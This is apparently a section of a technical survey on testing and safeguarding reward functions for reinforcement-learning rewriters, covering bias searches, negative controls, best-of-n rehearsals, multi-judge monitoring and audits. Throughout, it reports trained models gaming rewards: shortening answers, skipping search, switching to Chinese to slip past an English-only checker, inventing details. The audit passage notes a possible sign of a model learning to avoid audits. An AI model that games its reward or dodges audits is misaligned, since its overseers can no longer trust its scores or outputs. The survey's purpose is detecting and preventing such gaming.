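All of these tests need someone to suspect a particular feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to find candidates. The model reads several answers to the same question, along with their rewards, and proposes features that seem to raise the reward. Other language models then add each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them, and repeats the process.

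They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a successor to RewardBench. It produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 were confirmed on new questions. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. This was found by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led to tests of spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. A more worrying bias was a preference for false details in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, though Claude preferred the versions with them only 15.6% of the time.

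The method detects only disagreements between Claude and the reward model, so it misses any bias they share. It also compares an original answer with a single rewrite. Wang and colleagues use three different models as rewriters to reduce the side effects of rewriting, but all three could tidy the text in the same way, so the most important results are worth repeating with RATE.

Training may not exploit a bias that the search finds. For example, none of the sampled answers used triple spacing, and a model that never writes that way can't be rewarded for it. In a separate test with planted biases, the search was most likely to propose the right feature when a sizable share of the samples, but not nearly all of them, had that feature. A developer should therefore run the search on the rewriter's own outputs, where it is most likely to find biases that training could exploit.

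### Negative controls

A negative control is an input that should not earn a high reward. For a rewriter, the simplest is an unchanged copy of the source. Suppose a copy scores 0.3 for style and 1.0 for meaning, while a real rewrite scores 0.6 and 0.7. Both average 0.65, so a reward based on the average would score them equally. The geometric mean is 0.55 for the copy and 0.65 for the rewrite. This check takes a few minutes and could prevent a training run that teaches the model to copy.

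Padding is another useful control, but it is hard to add without changing the meaning. When Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims, their language model added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound empty but add a claim of their own. For 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded sentences, most of the human readers thought the meaning had changed. A program that blocked such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the readers still disagreed too often, and Chen and colleagues dropped padding from the study. For a rewriter, safer padding would be a repeated sentence or an "All rights reserved" at the end.

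A reward also has to fall when the meaning changes. A judge that gives every text the same score would pass every stability test, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it should. They asked seven language models whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, then made small edits that three human readers had checked.

| Edit to the claim | Share of verdicts that changed |
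|---|---|
| Harmless changes of format, tone or word order | 5.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all" | 44.5% |

On average, the judges detected only 31.9% of the changes in meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%. Chen and colleagues had set each judge's threshold so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict, which also made it less sensitive to edits that changed the meaning. A judge that compares a rewrite directly with its source might do better. The result still matters for simplification because the judges missed removed hedges most often, and shortening "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" makes a sentence easier to read.

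The scoring program also needs controls. Fetanat's program gave credit without running some of the tests, and a check with code known to be wrong would have exposed this. A developer can submit an empty output, an output in the wrong language and one with a known error, and confirm that the program runs every test it reports. The developer should also submit outputs known to be correct. Fetanat later had a problem with missing function names that made good code fail, and checks with only bad code would not have revealed it.

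### A rehearsal with best-of-n

Before training, a developer can test a reward with best-of-n selection, in which the starting model generates n rewrites of each text and the one with the highest reward is kept. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that, for large n, this method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence. The developer can score the same samples with every candidate reward, so comparing five rewards takes little more computation than testing one.

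A developer can judge the result by Landesberg's measure of recovery:

recovery = (quality of the chosen texts − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best texts − quality of a random choice)

Suppose readers rate four rewrites 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74. If a reward's choices average 0.82, it recovers about half of the possible improvement from 0.74 to 0.90. A reward that gives all four the same score recovers none of it, because the choice is still random.

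The developer can then raise n from 4 to 16 to 64 and score the chosen texts with a held-out evaluator. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that overoptimisation is also common when choosing the best of n texts. If quality starts to fall at a small n, the reward is probably unsafe to train on. Reading the chosen texts also helps. Before training, 7.67% of LLaMAX3's translations were in the wrong language. If these were spread evenly, about 72% of groups of 16 would contain at least one, and a developer who read the translations chosen with MetricX would probably have noticed the problem.

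Rare exploits are much harder to find with best-of-n. If the model uses a trick in one rewrite out of 10,000, a group of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing it. A rehearsal on a thousand texts would produce about six examples. These are easy to overlook, but training could still make the trick common. Best-of-n also can't move far from the starting model, because its KL divergence from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples per text.

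*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows that whether a model learns to exploit a flaw in the judge depends heavily on how often the model already produces the responses that the flaw rewards. In one test, the judge accepted every maths answer that was not in the required box. One model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model trained with the same judge gave only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. The same flaw may therefore be serious for only some rewriters, so developers should measure how often their own starting model produces each known exploit.

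A reward model that works well in best-of-n selection may still work poorly in training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that their benchmark's scores tracked best-of-n results closely but predicted the results of PPO training less well. A reward model with a high score could train a poor model if the two were built from different base models. A reward model related to the rewriter may therefore work better in training, but the held-out evaluator should be as unrelated to both as possible.

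Published rankings of reward models can't replace a trial run. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the results of using those models. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The correlations for the other two were no higher than 0.14.

The evidence suggests that a developer can easily find out before training that a reward is bad, but can't confirm that it will stay good, because a reward that passes every test on the starting model's outputs may still fail on the outputs that training produces.

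### Checks during training

A developer can first check the spread of rewards within each group, since GRPO needs real differences to learn from. Scoring the same rewrites several times shows how much of the spread is noise. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated scores for one rewrite have a standard deviation of 0.03, noise accounts for 0.0009 / 0.0025, or 36%, of the variance. That share grows if the spread between rewrites later shrinks while the noise stays the same. If the judge always gives identical text the same score, repeated scores will show no noise, so the repeats should differ slightly, for example in layout.

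The developer also has to rescore fresh outputs with another evaluator, because a reward can have a healthy spread and still not favour better texts. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps, on questions unlike those in training, with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. It records the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts as met, and the reward on the training task, which shows whether a supposed remedy has merely slowed training.

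The change in the gap matters more than its size. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. A judge that always scores 0.1 too high produces a constant gap, so a gap that widens from 0.1 to 0.3 suggests that the bias has grown.

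The gap between the two judges' scores can widen even without exploitation. If the training judge's score rises by two points for every point of real improvement and the held-out judge's rises by one, the gap will widen as the text gets better. A falling score from the held-out judge is a stronger warning. To avoid reacting to a single bad measurement, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* counts exploitation as having begun only when its rate is at least five percentage points above the starting level at two checks in a row.

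Using several model families makes the held-out score less dependent on one model's biases. Mahmoud and colleagues count a criterion as met in their reference score only if all three of their judges agree that it is. If each judge independently recognised 90% of the criteria that an answer met, the score would count only 73% of them. The reference score is therefore best for measuring changes, and its level isn't directly comparable with the training judge's. Neither the panel nor the self-internalisation gap can detect what the rubric leaves out.

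People can detect such omissions if they don't see the rubric. The evaluation in *iRULER* (2026), a study of tools for revising essays, is a good example. Two English tutors rated 96 essays without knowing which kind of feedback had shaped each revision. Both tutors rated 24 of the essays, to measure how closely they agreed, and they split the other 72. For a rewriter, readers should also see the original model's version and the trained model's version in random order. A hundred comparisons is a reasonable start but too few to detect small gains. If readers prefer the trained model's version in 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate is about 50% to 70%.

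Training should also be repeated with different random seeds. Fetanat's three runs with exact match as the reward gained 30.4 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 36. That is enough to show that training helped, but the interval is too wide to show that one reward is a point or two better than another. Scoring more texts from each run wouldn't solve this, because the run's seed affects all of them. Several rewrites of one source also shouldn't be treated as independent when calculating an interval, because they share that source.

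### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since a failure in the first two steps is reason enough to fix the reward first. Steps 1 to 6 come before training, 7 and 8 run during it, and 9 and 10 need a trained model. With a small budget, steps 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 are the ones to keep.

| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
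| 1. Run the scoring program on outputs known to be good and bad | Tests that never run, or good outputs that fail for a technical reason | Poor judgment by an evaluator that runs correctly |
| 2. Score unchanged copies, padded texts and texts with altered meaning | Known shortcuts | Shortcuts that nobody thought to try |
| 3. Compare the reward with readers' or experts' scores for two properties, among rewrites of the same text | A general impression that passes for a specific property | Errors that are rare before training |
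| 4. Use RATE on attributes that shouldn't matter, and reword texts in harmless ways | Sensitivity to a suspected feature | Features nobody suspects, and benefits that a feature brings indirectly |
| 5. Search automatically for biases in the rewriter's own outputs | Unexpected preferences | Preferences that the comparison judge shares |
| 6. Choose the best of 4, 16 and 64 rewrites, then read the winners | Tied scores and common exploits | Rare exploits that training could make common |
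| 7. Track the spread of rewards in each group against the noise | A reward that no longer distinguishes between outputs | Exploits that earn clearly different rewards |
| 8. Rescore fresh outputs regularly with judges from other model families | Growing errors specific to the training judge | Errors that the judges share, and gaps in a shared rubric |
| 9. Have readers compare versions without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote them | Changes that language models overlook or reward too generously | Small gains, and factual errors that need a specialist |
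| 10. Repeat training with new seeds and calculate intervals across runs | A lucky or unlucky run | A flaw that affects every run |

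## Whether stronger judges, combined rewards and audits solve the problem

Developers have tried four main remedies for rewards that fail during training: more accurate judges, combinations of several rewards, rewards that change as training proceeds, and audits by a better evaluator. All four have helped in some experiments, but none protects against a mistake that all the evaluators make.

### Stronger judges

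There is good evidence that a more accurate judge leaves less to exploit. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied chat models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with reward models of similar size as proxies. Two larger reward models supplied a "gold" score that stood in for true quality. They put both scores on the same scale and defined

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

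This is one minus the transfer ratio, so 0 means full transfer, 1 means none, and values above 1 mean a reversal. They call proxy reward without matching gold reward "rent", by analogy with firms that profit from a regulator's favour instead of producing more.

When each model wrote 64 answers and kept the one its proxy scored highest, the average index fell from 0.42 with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Those comparisons were labelled using the gold score, so more data brought the proxies closer to it by design. Still, the result agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that a stronger judge gave much less undeserved credit.

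A proxy's accuracy doesn't determine what a model learns from it, however. Wang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that were each 79.8% accurate. They then asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Model | Proxy | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
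|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and the Llama proxy to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Training therefore produced nearly opposite habits, even though the two proxies were equally accurate.

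Using a proxy from the model's own family was less of a problem. These proxies scored the model's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other proxies did, but the model did not exploit them more during training. A constant bonus like this would not affect GRPO, but it could distort a final comparison between models from different families.

### A checker that passes too much

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, report a case where what they call a stronger checker made things worse. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical literature and answer questions. A checker split each answer into claims and marked each one as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it, or neutral. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward was

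C × (1 + F)

where C measures how well the answer matches a reference and F is the average score of its claims. A supported claim adds the checker's confidence, a neutral one adds zero, and a contradicted one subtracts 1.5 times the confidence.

Suppose an answer makes one supported claim with a confidence of 0.9, so F is 0.9. If the model adds two more supported claims and one contradicted claim, all with the same confidence, F falls to (2.7 − 1.35) / 4, or about 0.34. Unless the extra claims improve C enough to offset this drop, the model gets a higher reward for the shorter answer.

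With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the model learned three shortcuts in turn. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. A penalty for very short answers raised it to 216, but then the model stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A bonus for searching fixed this, though answers shrank again to 141 characters. The model then began to answer in Chinese, which the checker's English-only instructions did not cover. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

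"Stronger" here means the checker passed more claims, not that it was more accurate. GPT-4o-mini marked 86% of claims as supported, while a small medical classifier marked 54%. A third checker, based on a medical language model's probabilities, marked at least 97% as neutral, although the same model does well on balanced tests of the task. This was partly because the system had cut each retrieved passage to a sentence or two. Restoring more of the text raised the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%.

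The spread of verdicts matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose a group has eight answers, each containing one claim, and the verdicts are independent. A checker that marks 97% of claims as neutral gives all eight the same verdict in about 78% of groups. One that passes 86% of claims passes all eight in about 30% of groups, and one that passes 54% does so in fewer than 1%. A balanced test set doesn't reveal how often verdicts will be identical, because its mix of claims differs from the mix the model produces.

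However, the spread of verdicts doesn't fully explain the shortcuts. The medical classifier passed 85% of the claims from another model, Qwen3 4B, without setting off the same sequence. The trained models also differed little in answer quality. On a measure of similarity to doctors' answers, they scored 0.600 with the classifier, 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.599 with the checker that marked nearly everything as neutral, and 0.601 with GPT-4o-mini and all the repairs. The untrained model scored 0.538. Each result comes from one training run. The study is good evidence that a checker's distribution of verdicts needs monitoring, but not that a moderate checker trains a better model.

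### Weighted sums and gates

The simplest way to combine a reward for the intended change with one for meaning is a weighted sum. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) uses a weighted sum of two classifier scores, one for how appropriate the argument is and one for similarity to the original. The weights determine how much loss in one score a gain in the other can offset. With weights of 0.6 for appropriateness and 0.4 for similarity, for example, a gain of 0.2 in appropriateness offsets a loss of 0.3 in similarity.

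Each score's influence also depends on how much it varies. If rewrites of the same text differ by about 0.02 in similarity and about 0.2 in appropriateness, weights of 0.9 on similarity and 0.1 on appropriateness give the two scores roughly equal influence in GRPO.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Dr Genré, their general rewriter. The first weights agreement with the instruction at 9/16, coherence at 2/16 and conciseness at 5/16 for every task. The second varies the weights by task. For correcting facts, it raises the weight on coherence to 6/16, because correcting a birth date, for instance, may require changing the person's age elsewhere in the text. The table compares both versions with a model trained only to imitate example rewrites. Gemini 1.5 Ultra, which supplied no rewards, scored agreement and coherence. The edit ratio measures how much of the text changed, and lower is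 better.

| Task | Training | Agreement | Coherence | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Imitation | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.021 |
| | Same weights for all tasks | 0.793 | 0.652 | 0.058 |
| | Weights for this task | 0.788 | 0.640 | 0.027 |
| Changing style | Imitation | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.108 |
| | Same weights for all tasks | 0.943 | 0.680 | 0.120 |
| | Weights for this task | 0.964 | 0.683 | 0.154 |
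| Editing emails | Imitation | 0.931 | 0.847 | 0.104 |
| | Same weights for all tasks | 0.958 | 0.855 | 0.128 |
| | Weights for this task | 0.965 | 0.867 | 0.124 |

The gains transferred to Gemini, most clearly in the coherence of corrected texts. But the reward weights did not reliably control the model's behavior. For facts and emails, the task-specific version put less weight on conciseness (2/16 instead of 5/16) yet made fewer edits.

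The evaluation was also flawed because, in direct comparisons of emails, the size of Dr Genré's lead depended heavily on the order in which the judge saw them. When Dr Genré's email came second, the judge's average confidence was 0.435 for Dr Genré and 0.097 for the imitation model. When it came first, Dr Genré was still ahead, but the figures were 0.258 and 0.206. The evaluation did not include any human readers.

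A gate is stricter than a weighted sum because it gives no reward to an output that fails a requirement. If the gate is the whole reward, however, a rewrite that barely passes earns as much as a good one. Li and colleagues compared Dr Genré with an earlier rewriter trained this way, using a pass-or-fail test of entailment, amount of editing and length. On the style task, the earlier rewriter had the best entailment score, 0.926, but its agreement was only 0.904 and its edit ratio was 0.250. Its outputs were much longer, averaging 181 words against 101.

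Multiplying a weighted sum of scores by a pass-or-fail gate prevents high scores from making up for a failed check. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to improve a research agent's prompts. A wrong answer gets zero, and a right one gets a weighted sum of four citation scores. A rewriter of patient leaflets could similarly get zero for losing a dosage and otherwise be scored for simplicity and fluency. The gate is only as reliable as the check for dosages, and if every rewrite in a group fails that check, the model learns nothing from that group.

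Another common addition, a length penalty, helped in the Catalan study, where padding raised SARI, but made results worse in Wang and colleagues' study. Their Qwen model, trained with the Qwen proxy alone, beat the starting model in 66.6% of comparisons by two outside judges. With a length penalty, the rate fell to 60.4%. Formatting accounted for about 35% of this model's rent and length for about 22%, so the penalty addressed only part of the problem, and it probably also removed useful detail.

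### Averaging several reward models

Averaging works when reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance U, and the individual parts are independent. The average of n models has an error variance of

S + U/n

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the earlier invented example, true simplicity had a variance of 0.04 across rewrites of one text, and the reward's error had a variance of 0.36. The table shows how much true simplicity rises for each point of reward.

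| Reward models averaged | All error independent (S = 0, U = 0.36) | Error mostly shared (S = 0.32, U = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.11 |

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version that does not assume normally distributed scores. If the errors average out to zero across reward models, training on the average of enough models gives the same result as training on the true reward. Averaging does not remove the harm from errors that the models share.

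They also show that the harm from an error can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Under the exp(reward/β) weighting described earlier, a shared error that overrates an output by 0.5 multiplies the output's weight by about 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested averaging and similar methods on real reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the smallest ones averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

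Groups of five reward models worked better than single ones, and groups with different pretraining worked better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked against every group. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and chatbot answers repeated stock formats. All the reward models were trained on the same data, so using different seeds could not remove the patterns they had all learned from it.

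Combining proxies from different model families doesn't guarantee better results either. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of its scores from the Qwen and Llama proxies, so that it had to satisfy both. Its win rate fell from 66.6% with a single proxy to 61.4%, and its answers grew to 728 tokens. Both proxies had rewarded length, and neither could check facts. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score worked less well than taking an average or a median, so that rule may have contributed.

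### Rewards that change during training

A fixed reward model can become unreliable because it learned from outputs that the model being trained soon stops producing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, had this problem when translating colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5 7B, the translator they wanted to improve, and it was right 99.5% of the time. But the translator's output changed during training. It learned to add content that was not in the source, and did worse than a copy that had only imitated GPT-4o.

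RIVAL trains a reward model and a translator against each other in rounds. After each round, the reward model learns to rank the strong translations above the translator's latest ones, with some older translations mixed in. The translator then trains against the updated reward model. One round raised the overall rating from GPT-4o to 3.68, compared with 3.46 for imitation. A second round lowered it to 3.53, although the score from COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, rose slightly.

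To stabilise training, the reward model can also learn to predict each translation's BLEU score. The table shows results on standard translation tests after the last round. Training covered English and Chinese, but not German.

| Training | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | English–German BLEU | English–German COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
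| Imitation | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
| Contest | 30.14 | 71.91 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| Contest with BLEU | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

In the bottom row, BLEU is no longer a held-out metric, but COMETKiwi is still held out, and it also improved for Chinese. The German results got worse on both metrics, though less than with imitation. RIVAL's supply of strong translations keeps its reward tied to translation quality. For subtitles, these translations came from GPT-4o, which also judged the results, so a translator could score well by adopting GPT-4o's habits, good or bad.

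*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole reward system instead of retraining a reward model. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reads recent outputs and their scores and looks for a fault in the scoring. It can propose changes to the criteria, how a judge scores them, or how the scores are combined. For example, it might replace a general quality score with a deduction for invented statistics. The program then rescores the same outputs with the old reward and each proposed one. It adopts a proposed reward only if that reward corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones alone, and still gives different scores to different answers to the same question.

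The next table shows results for Qwen3 4B on writing and roleplay. The quality scores are averages from three language models not used in training. The exploit rate is the share of writing outputs with known signs of reward hacking.

| Reward | Writing | Roleplay | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
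| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 | – |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |
| EvoRS's final reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – |

The advantage is small in writing but large in roleplay. When the model trained on EvoRS's final reward from the beginning, it did no better at roleplay than with no training (bottom row), so EvoRS did not simply discover a better reward. A reward designed to correct faults that appear late in training may be of little use to a model that doesn't have them yet.

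A changing reward makes progress harder to measure, since its score can rise because the model improved or because the scoring changed. EvoRS also has no human ratings or reference texts to anchor it. Its rescoring shows whether a revision fixes the fault that GPT-5.4 identified, but not whether GPT-5.4 was right to call it a fault. To check the results independently, Li and colleagues used the three outside judges, audited outputs for kinds of exploit that they had chosen in advance and hidden from GPT-5.4, and compared the rewards with blind rankings of answers to the same question. But these checks also rely on language models, which may share GPT-5.4's preferences.

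### Audits

An audit brings a better evaluator into training for a small share of outputs. Without audits, reinforcement learning in the experiments of Wang and colleagues ended with capture indices from 0.41 to 0.66, so roughly half of the gain on the proxy was rent. They then audited each output with probability p. An unaudited output received its proxy score, and an audited one received

gold score − F × max(0, rent − τ)

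Here rent is the proxy score minus the gold score, F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting model's outputs met.

Suppose an output scores 2.0 on the proxy and 0.8 on gold. Its rent is 1.2, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.7 by 0.5. If the output is audited, its reward is 0.8 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.7 with F at 5, and 0.8 − 50 × 0.5 = −24.2 with F at 50. The expected fine is the same if audits are ten times rarer in the second case. The two policies did not deter equally well, contrary to the prediction of a classic economic theory of crime.

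| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 66.6% |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% audited, F = 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| About 5% audited, chosen by disagreement, F = 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the extreme penalties, which let a few outputs dominate each update. Unlike GRPO, their training method does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Rare, severe penalties could also fail in GRPO, but for a different reason. An enormous penalty on one of eight outputs would push its advantage towards −2.65 and the other seven all towards 0.38, which would erase the differences between those seven.

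The targeted audits in the bottom row checked outputs that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They did better than random audits at 5%, but the difference could be due to chance. As the model changed, the share of outputs they covered rose from 5% to 8.2%, which was more than planned. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. This may be an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

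The training runs produced 307,200 outputs (600 × 64 × 8), so auditing even 2% of them means more than 6,000 audits, far more than human readers could do. The gold evaluator will therefore usually be a model, and audits can't correct that model's own mistakes.

### Stopping early, and evaluators that wear out

A developer can also keep the same reward and stop training when a held-out score stops rising. How much this helps depends on what the score would have done next. Stopping early would have let Mahmoud and colleagues' model keep more of its gain. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the gold score stayed flat from step 370 of 600, so stopping there would have saved computation and avoided further rent but hardly improved quality. Early stopping can at most preserve the best version that training reached.

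Choosing a saved version of the model by its held-out score also means that score is no longer an independent check. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will be about 0.015 too high on average, because the developer picked the version whose error raised its score the most.

Lumer and colleagues measured a much larger effect. Their program wrote several versions of an agent's prompts and kept the one that did best on 24 validation tasks. They repeated this three times and tested each winner on 500 tasks about new topics.

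| Run | Gain on the tasks used for choosing | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

On average, only half of the apparent gain remained, probably because luck could strongly affect scores with 24 tasks and a noisy judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run was memorised answers to training questions, but these can't explain the drop, because the training and validation tasks had no topics in common.

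Testing on new texts removes this kind of luck, but not an evaluator's bias. If a judge overrates long answers, choosing versions by its scores will favour long answers, and the judge will overrate them again on new texts, so only a different evaluator can reveal the bias. The effect is much weaker than in training, because a choice among ten versions carries little information about the judge's preferences, but it builds up as the developer also uses the judge to set weights, compare rewards and decide when to stop.

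A developer therefore needs at least three evaluators: one to supply the reward, one to guide decisions during development, and one for the final test. Wang and colleagues, for example, stopped treating the gold score as neutral once audits had brought it into training, and relied on two judges from another model family for the main result. If people will read the rewriter's output, human readers are the natural choice for the final test, since the developer needs their judgments only once.
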